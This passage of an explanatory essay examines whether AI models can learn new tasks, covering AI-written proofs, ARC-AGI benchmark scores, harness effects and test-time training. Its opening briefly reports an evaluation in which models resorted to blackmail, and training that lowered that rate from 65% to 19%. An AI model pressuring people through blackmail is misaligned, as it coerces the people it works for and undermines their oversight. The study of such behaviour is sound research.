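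A much smaller set of 3 million tokens, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked just as well, although it looked less like the test. The model trained on it also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

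The copies of the test did not work best, so surface similarity to the training data did not decide everything. The advice examples differ from the test in format and in who faces the dilemma, but the same principles apply to both. Training helped when it rewarded something that the new situation also required, as with the single-answer problems in Pang and Wang's study. The quality of the examples mattered too. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, the rate went back up to 19%.

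Claude's private reasoning was turned off in these experiments, so they concern the explanations it gives to users. They provide evidence about what carries over from training, but not about the effects of thinking for longer.

### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest evidence against the claim that these systems can only retrieve comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Valiant's conjecture is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, the still unproved conjecture that the answers to some problems are easy to check but hard to find.

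The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates both for a three-by-three grid of the numbers 1 to 9, and gets 0 for the determinant and 450 for the permanent. The formulas for larger grids also differ only in their signs, and the number of terms in each grows very quickly with the size of the grid. The determinant has shortcuts that avoid most of this work, but the theorem implies that the permanent has no such shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications.

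Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the size of the result. For an n-by-n grid, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c > 0. A polynomial such as nᵏ equals exp(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's exponent is 5/4 instead of 4/3, which leads to the same conclusion.

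According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper, and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation.

Nobody had proved the statement before, so these proofs could not have been stored answers from the training text. But the statement was decades old, and the rules of inference are the same as in any other proof. Aaronson writes that both proofs end with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century method for building an object that differs from every item on a list. In the terms used at the start, a proof like this is mainly a new combination of known parts, rather than a task whose rules the solver has to discover.

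But the combination went well beyond what people had managed. A difficult compression step precedes the diagonalization, and neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme mathematicians had developed for closely related questions. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge considers the result far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

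Some AI proofs also contain new parts. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to compute even slightly better approximations than the known ones. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers in the field normally use. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help.

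An internal research system might change its weights while it works, so these proofs don't necessarily come from a frozen model. A better example is a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They write that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available model, running at high reasoning effort.

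The models could have retrieved a template, such as "try a known technique, see where it fails and adjust it", and still solved new problems, because a template like that is so general. The same was true of the transformers that learned linear regression. These results don't affect Chollet's narrower claim about base LLMs, because these systems reasoned at length before answering.

### What the checker contributes

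Lean can check whether a model's proof is correct and, if not, identify which step fails. Like the lock with clicking dials, it gives feedback before the whole solution is right. A model can also break a proof into smaller statements and check each one separately, which can catch an error before thousands of later steps depend on it. In the column example, a model with 99% accuracy per step would almost certainly get a long sum wrong. With a check after each column and a chance to try again, the same model could add numbers of almost any length.

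Checking also lets people trust proofs that are too long to read. In November 2026, Anthropic models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been wrong. People make such mistakes too. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that a 2019 attempt to prove his own conjecture turned out to be fallacious, before AI proved it in 2026.

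The ideas have to come from the model, since the checker only tests them. If each of the 73,000 lines in the VP ≠ VNP proof had offered only two choices, there would have been 2⁷³⁰⁰⁰ possible proofs, and no computer could test more than a negligible share of them. The model had to propose promising steps often enough for checking to be useful, and it learned to do that in training. A checker can also help with training by grading an unlimited number of practice problems for reinforcement learning.

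Most questions have no checker like Lean. A forecast can be checked only after the event, and people may disagree about whether advice was good. Kutasov and colleagues had this problem when they selected training examples of good behaviour in dilemmas. They first used an LLM as a judge to filter the examples. They also tried the model that Anthropic was using to score responses in its regular training, but the results were even worse, probably because that model was a poor judge of how an AI should act in such dilemmas.

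## The ARC-AGI tests of learning a new task on the spot

A model searching for a proof already knows the rules of logic. In Chollet's ARC tests, the solver has to discover the rules too, so a model that can only retrieve should fail. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has released three versions. AI models did very badly on each at first, but by late 2026 the best models scored above 90% on all three. On the third, they needed software that preserved more of their earlier work between moves.

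### One grid puzzle

Willison (2024) describes one puzzle that has single blue squares and some larger rectangles. The solution is to draw a line between the blue squares and turn every rectangle it crosses blue. The solver has to infer this from the example grids.

A single example usually fits several rules. Suppose a blue square on the left edge of a grid moves to the right edge. The rule could be to flip the grid left to right, or to slide the square as far right as it will go. A second example with the square in the middle column distinguishes these rules, because a flip leaves the square in place. As with the curves through three points, the examples alone don't determine the rule, so the solver needs some sense of which rules are likely.

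An LLM receives the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour. An answer counts only if every cell is right. A grid of 10 by 10 cells in ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible contents, so a random guess has almost no chance of being right. Looking up answers shouldn't work either, because ARC Prize keeps the puzzles it uses for scoring secret. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it has to send to the companies' computers. Competition entries run offline on a private set.

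### Scores on the grid puzzles

On the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted by Willison. Models had grown enormously in between, and Chollet concluded that making them larger was not the solution. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the focus on ever-larger models had blurred the distinction between memorised skills and general intelligence.

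The 5% also depended partly on how people used the model. With Greenblatt's method of generating and checking programs, the same model solved half of a different set of ARC puzzles.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The extra computing cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, which exist for that purpose, so o3 had seen the format before even if the rules in the test were new.

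ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format as ARC-AGI-1. In late 2025, ARC Prize (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 37.6% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 31%. The company Poetiq raised Gemini's score to 54% with software that repeatedly checked and revised the model's answers, at about 38 times the cost per puzzle. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

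### Signs of ARC puzzles in the training data

Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't stop a model from training on very similar ones. ARC Prize found evidence of this when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer. The prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those digits stand for in ARC. A solver couldn't work that out from the grids, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC material.

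Knowing the colour code doesn't help anyone find a puzzle's rule, so this is evidence of exposure but not of how much the exposure helped. ARC Prize thought the exposure was helping models on both versions, but could not tell how much or whether developers had intended it. It attributed the help to the public and secret puzzles being too similar, so that a model trained on plenty of public material could do well on the secret puzzles without having seen any of them.

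ARC Prize nonetheless credited reasoning models with some real fluid intelligence, because they could adapt to tasks further from what they knew. But it thought they still needed broad knowledge of the field a task came from. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on the 2025 competition, describes their performance as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". ARC Prize concluded that it needed a new kind of test.

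### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version on 25 March. It consists of small turn-based games made by human designers. The games come with no instructions and don't state their rules or goals. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then apply this on later levels that add new elements. In one game, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to copy a target picture, but at the start it knows only that there are some numbered actions.

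The designers left language and other cultural knowledge out of the games. Like the grid puzzles, the games use notions such as objects and movement, so they test the ability to recombine familiar elements. There are 135 games, 25 of them public.

A model's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model earns little credit if it uses far more actions than the baseline or finishes only the first of several levels. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game and scored 0.15% for that game.

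At launch, ARC Prize gave scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. The 100% means that at least two people without special training solved each game. It is not a typical person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. An average well below 100% is expected, because about half of the people who complete a level need more actions than the median, and others don't complete it.

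### How models failed in May 2026

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but never worked out how the whole game worked. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never worked out that turning the container and then dipping it would produce the target.

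The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea. A system that retrieved the nearest stored template would behave this way, so these mistakes are good evidence for Chollet's view of those models.

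Sometimes a model completed a level despite inferring the wrong rule. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to produce the right idea but kept generating others. ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to get descriptions of its reasoning, so those replays are not the runs behind its official score.

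### What the models could remember

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that a large part of the reason was the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

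OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With the same weights, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

With the harness, the score almost tripled on the same set of games. Some reports overstated this effect. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) compared 38.3% with 7.8% and concluded that the harness had multiplied the score by about five, but only the 7.8% was for the hidden games.

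OpenAI's finding helps explain some of what the replays from May showed. A model that can't remember why it made its last move will keep reopening questions it had already settled, as GPT-5.5 did. Forgetting doesn't explain why a model would mistake an unfamiliar game for Breakout, though it could make the mistake harder to correct. Memory was also not Sol's only problem, since even with its memory intact it scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

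### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the hidden games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, much like OpenAI's July settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
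|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort affects the score a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no adapter. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history.

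The 96.7% result also shows that long private reasoning before each move was not essential. This counts against the view that a language model can handle novelty only by reasoning at length. But it doesn't refute Chollet's claim about base models, because Astra had received the training given to reasoning models and could still write notes as it played.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed a level, which makes it harder to beat. But the number of actions is only one measure of how efficiently someone learns. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each game they completed, so they were rewarded for finishing games but not for using fewer actions. A person may also press a button just to see what happens, where a model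 would think first.

Astra learned from less experience of the games than people did, but its thinking cost more. The run cost $17,332. Even if it had included all 110 games outside the public set, that would be nearly $160 a game, compared with about $13 for a person before bonuses.

### Astra's notes and tools

ARC Prize says that Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up as it went along, which turned each scene into a compact set of logical rules. Other models had done something similar, but less exactly. In one game Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded the coordinates of each control, or the turn number and the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing.

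These notes, in which Astra wrote down both the rule and the plan, are close to what the models in May failed to produce. Opus 4.7, for example, detected that an action turned a container but did not derive a rule it could use for planning.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs for parts of the game it had discovered while playing, first for finding routes, then for combat, and then for guards that move. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This result is for the model and its tools together, whereas the human testers had no such tools.

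### Other harnesses and newer models

Several groups have built harnesses specifically for these games, including Schema and WorldModeler. A harness changes what a model sees and can do, but not its weights. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reported a score of 99.95% with a harness based on PRO-LONG. The harness logs every move. The agent reads the log and writes its next plan to a file, and the harness carries out the plan and records the result. Strands Agents says PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema and WorldModeler while using between a sixth and a quarter as much text.

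Building more tools around a model doesn't always improve its results. Tufa Labs, a research group that won an early prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images as well as text. ARC Prize reports that the group's hand-crafted tools made its results worse.

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December. The last three rows of this table show the results for three of the newest general-purpose models, taken from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

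| Model | Month of score or report, 2026 | Standard harness | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
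| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

In the separate competition for open-source entries, which can include systems that train on each puzzle, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The top score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. The winning score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%, and nobody claimed the grand prize of $700,000.

Constantin notes that many reports of Astra's launch, including one from her own outlet's newsroom, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. She also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published Astra metrics after the launch. ARC Prize still gives 62.7% and 99.9%, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now has results from both harnesses.

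### How much credit the harness deserves

The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games. It preserves only what the model has seen or worked out, and the human testers could also remember their earlier moves. The adapter's score is therefore more relevant for judging whether a system with frozen weights can learn a new task. The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games with that harness too.

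The harness also can't explain the improvement from Sol to Astra. With reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the hidden ones at every level of effort. Sol found the hidden games harder than the public ones, so the real gap may be wider. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

Specialised harnesses account for more of the results obtained with them, because people designed them for these games and gave the models tools such as a code interpreter. The model still had to discover the rules of each game.

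### Whether the games were still new to Astra

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games after ARC-AGI-3 came out. A company could learn the format from the 25 public games and produce thousands more. In February, before the launch, Chollet predicted that scores would "go up fast" if the big companies targeted the test directly, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. A user quotes his post in a forum thread started by intenex.

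Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did this, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points for general ability, the same as Sol, even though Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times as high. Training aimed at this type of game could produce that uneven jump, but so could a real improvement in exploring unfamiliar environments, because the Artificial Analysis tests concentrate on knowledge, code and understanding text. A broader index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 tests, put Astra clearly first.

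Even if Astra had practiced on similar games, it could not have just looked up stored solutions, because it had to work out the rules of each hidden game while playing. The regression transformers described earlier trained on tens of thousands of functions and then learned new ones of the same type from a prompt. Astra may have done something similar with games. If so, its skill might carry over poorly to unfamiliar tasks other than small grid games.

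Evidence from other games would help settle this. OpenAI points out that Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data could have included a great deal about the original.

### Chollet, ARC Prize and Marcus

Around the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet explained the low scores much as he had explained earlier failures. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he says that models rely on memorisation and retrieval, and do badly because they have never played "that particular game before or games like it". He thinks they store more knowledge than any person but have very little ability to recombine it during a test.

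Astra's results are hard to reconcile with Chollet's explanation. If the hidden games were still unlike anything in its training, Astra solved them by recombining what it knew, which Chollet said models could barely do. His explanation could still be right if Astra's training had come to include similar games, but then the test would no longer measure how well a model learns a new task on the spot, which was its purpose.

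According to a quotation in the thread started by intenex, Chollet said after Astra's release that he had expected a leading model to master the test in about a year, and that it had happened "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He added that new models would challenge views people had formed by using older ones. Pixel Magazine reports that he brought forward his forecast for AGI.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in what leading models can do and says it meets the standard set by ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Before Astra's result, Chollet had told Fast Company that even a nearly perfect score would not amount to human-level intelligence.

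Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on the day of the release. He calls the system impressive and feels vindicated by its notes. He has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules, and Astra's notes contain such descriptions. The notes don't show whether OpenAI built special machinery for handling symbols or whether an ordinary network learned to write them. Marcus complains that little is known about how the system works.

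Marcus thinks the key unknown is how robust this ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and better results where a computer can check the answer. He calls his whole reaction very tentative. He also mentions ten tasks from a bet he made in 2024 with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had completed any of them. One task, in the list gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 tests a much simpler version of that task.

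### What short, deterministic games cannot show

The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who sees a button turn an object once can rely on it to do so again in the same situation. Most things outside a game are less regular. If a button worked either 50% or 70% of the time, a player would need about 60 presses to tell which with 95% confidence. A model that forms good theories from single observations might do badly when it has to collect many observations and allow for chance.

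Each game also has a fixed goal, and the player can see which level it has reached. When it reaches a new level, it knows it did something right, even if it misunderstands why, as Opus 4.7 did. Someone running a business or studying a disease may wait years for such feedback, or may have to decide what the goal should be.

Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that the games contain the right ingredients of intelligence on a very small scale. They have few possible actions and simple rules, and learning one takes five or ten minutes, whereas a person goes on learning for decades. Everything Astra learned about a game could fit into its notes and a summary of its moves. The test therefore can't show whether a frozen model could use notes and summaries to accumulate as much experience as a person gains in a profession.

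ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require a new idea. The organisers accept that current AI can work through open mathematical problems once somebody has stated them formally. The earlier tests used tasks that ordinary people find easy, so a model's failure pointed to an ability that people have and the model lacks. Many people would also struggle to invent something new, so ARC Prize will need to measure how well people do on the invention tasks before it can interpret a low score the same way.

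## Changing the weights during use

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing notes while its weights stayed frozen. A system can instead keep training while it works on a problem. Its curve is then no longer static, so the second step of Chollet's argument doesn't apply to it.

The x² example shows how much training during use can change the curve's predictions. The three training examples had no effect on the extra unit, c·ReLU(x − 2). Suppose c is still zero when a user supplies a fourth example, that 3 gives 9, where the fitted curve gives 7. Training c alone brings it to 2, which corrects that answer. Near the new example, at x = 4, the prediction rises from 10 to 14, close to the right answer of 16. Far from it, at x = 10, the prediction rises from 28 to 44, but the right answer is 100.

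### Training on a puzzle's own examples

Test-time training needs questions with known answers. An ARC puzzle supplies a few in its demonstrations, which are pairs of input and output grids that illustrate the rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the median number of demonstrations is three. If a puzzle has demonstrations A, B and C, a program can make a practice puzzle by showing the model A and B and asking for the output of C. It can hold out A or B in the same way.

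The program can then turn and flip the grids. A grid has four rotations, counting its original position, and each of these has a mirror image, which makes eight versions. Three practice puzzles in eight versions give 24. In outline, the procedure is:

```
for each puzzle:
    weights = copy of the pretrained weights
    practice = the 24 practice puzzles
    repeat a few times:
        take gradient steps on the practice puzzles
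    answer the test input with the changed weights
    discard the changed weights
```

Rotating a puzzle can change its rule. If the original rule is to slide a square right, a quarter turn clockwise changes the rule to sliding the square down. The model therefore practises on a group of related rules, and each practice puzzle has its own examples. A puzzle with only two demonstrations yields 16 practice puzzles with one example each, and a single example often fits several rules.

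Changing every weight of a large model for every puzzle takes a lot of memory, so many systems use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a layer's weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training changes only A and B, so removing them restores the original model exactly.

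Akyürek, Damani and colleagues showed in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* that this kind of practice improves accuracy on ARC, according to Nguyen and Trinh (2026) in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) found that the improvement came from learning how each input relates to its output, which is what a solver has to work out in a new puzzle, rather than from extra practice with coloured grids in general. The researchers trained a fresh adapter for each puzzle and compared the results with those of the untrained starting point. Accuracy rose with a little training and further with more, but the improvement vanished when they replaced the outputs in the demonstrations with wrong ones of the same structure.

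*ARCANA* (2026) reports a related test of a small system with 48 million weights, which reached an accuracy of 32.5%. Removing the training on each puzzle lowered its accuracy by 7.5%, and removing another component lowered it by 10.8%. These figures warrant some caution, because the paper describes a rival system, NVARC, as using a different language model from the one Nguyen and Trinh worked with.

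### Adapting to pictures without answers

A classifier given blurred or unusual photographs has no worked examples to learn from, but a program can still train it by self-supervision, making a question and its answer from the picture. For example, the program can rotate the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to identify the rotation. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues, proposed doing this training during use.

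Training the model to predict a picture's rotation helps if the features that reveal the rotation also help to identify the object. Recognising legs at the bottom of a picture, for example, might help with both tasks. A photograph of a ball or a satellite image of a forest may have no right way up, so training on its rotation can change the shared weights for no benefit.

Another option is to train the network to be more confident. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. Training that rewards confidence will push the 60% towards 100%, whether or not the picture shows a cat. This may improve the classifier's wrong guesses on the new pictures if most of its guesses are right, but it strengthens the errors if most are wrong. A classifier that answers "cat" with complete certainty for every picture satisfies this training objective perfectly,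 so a long run of adjustments can ruin a model that was working reasonably well.

ARC puzzles avoid the problem because the demonstrations come with correct answers. Most questions that people ask a chatbot do not.

### Competition entries from 2024 to 2026

Entries to the ARC Prize competition run offline, so entrants can't use commercial models and have had more reason than most developers to change a model's weights during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* credits test-time training with the top scores in both 2024 and 2025.

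Nguyen and Trinh describe the 2024 entry from a team called the ARChitects, who trained a language model to write grids as text, then trained it again on each test puzzle's demonstrations. The model generated several candidate answers, and the system ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each one when the puzzle was rotated or reflected. The system scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

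The 2025 winner, NVARC, followed the same design with a model of at most 4 billion weights and a much larger supply of machine-made puzzles. It scored 24.03% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize, it was an ensemble that combined the adapted language model with parts based on a small network described below. The ARChitects (2025) came second with 16.53%. They first improved their older system, partly by fine-tuning it on one puzzle at a time, and then switched to a model that fills in and revises a whole grid. MindsAI came third with 12.64% and also trained during the test.

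These systems combined so many methods that it is hard to tell from their scores how much the weight changes contributed. Training also leaves less time for other work, since the 2026 rules allow twelve hours on four graphics cards for 240 hidden puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle.

Nguyen and Trinh compared ways of using that time with three open models, each tested on the same 120 of the hidden puzzles:

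| Model | Total weights | Method during the run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's model, after further training on real puzzles | 4 billion | Trains on each puzzle, then answers directly | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Reasons at length, writes a program to check its answer | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, before pruning | Reasons at length, tests programs with a tool | 56.67% |

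The two reasoning models did better without changing their weights for each puzzle, which shows why entrants moved towards reasoning once open models could do it within the limits. But these two models are also larger and newer, so the table doesn't show that reasoning beats test-time training in models of the same size.

Training before the run had mixed results in the same study. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised the average score of NVARC's model from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better use of the four cards accounted for the rest of the gain. Nguyen and Trinh also built 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules, but no version trained on them beat the one trained on real puzzles alone.

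The artificial puzzles differed from the real ones in simple ways. For example, the output grid had the same shape as the input in 10.2% of the artificial pairs but 69.8% of the real ones, and the artificial input grids were about twice as large. These differences may explain why nearly 100,000 extra artificial puzzles helped less than about 2,000 real ones.

By the end of the 2026 competition, scores were far higher. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but doesn't say whether Chen's system changed its weights. It may not have, because test-time adaptation in this broad sense includes reasoning and search with frozen weights.

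More details are public about another highly ranked system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, the system trains no weights on the test games and learns only through its context and files.

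Frieder's system did use altered weights in a more limited way. One submission for each test included weights trained in advance with reinforcement learning. The ARC-AGI-2 version loaded them at the start. The ARC-AGI-3 version switched to them six hours into its nine-hour run, so the model changed during use, but the new weights had not been trained on the games in the test. Frieder credits the results to many design and training choices rather than to any single component.

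Training on each puzzle was central to the winning entries of 2024 and 2025, but one of the strongest systems of 2026 learned the test games without it. General-purpose models now also score highly without such training, reaching up to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, 2026).

### Small networks trained from scratch

Some ARC systems have no large pretrained model behind them, so they give a clearer view of what training during the test can do.

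CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts each puzzle with only 76,000 weights, all random, and trains them on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one ordinary graphics card. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles (20% to 34% across the sets tested) and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. Listing a grid of 100 cells in ten colours takes about 332 bits, since each cell takes log₂10, or about 3.32 bits. Listing three such outputs takes about 997 bits. A 200-bit rule that produced all three outputs from their inputs would be a much shorter description, and it would also give an answer for the test input. CompressARC uses gradient descent to reduce an estimate of the total description length, whereas other systems might search through possible programs.

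A network that starts from random weights and is trained on only one puzzle can't be retrieving a rule learned from other puzzles. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that gradient descent is useful only where training data are dense. But its designers supplied knowledge by building much of the network so that certain changes to a puzzle, such as rotating it, produce matching changes in the answer. Part of the solution was therefore in the architecture, as it was in the networks that extrapolated because people had supplied a minimum or Newton's formula.

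The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights. It starts with a guess at the answer and revises it up to 16 times, using the same network each time. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

*ARC Prize 2025* groups TRM with systems that train a new network for each task, using only that task's examples, but this description fits CompressARC better. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that models like TRM train on many puzzles together, including the test puzzles' demonstrations. The program expands each puzzle into 1,000 altered copies. The network also learns an embedding for each puzzle, which is a list of numbers that identifies it.

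Such a network receives a test input without the puzzle's demonstrations, and the puzzle's embedding is the only link between the two. The finished network can't solve a new puzzle until someone trains it further, because it has no embedding for that puzzle. This is nearly the opposite of in-context learning, where the examples are in the prompt and the weights don't change.

Later versions are cheaper or somewhat more accurate. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, that also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. It also cites a larger recursive model, trained for twice as long, that reached 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in the 2026 competition.

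### Forgetting

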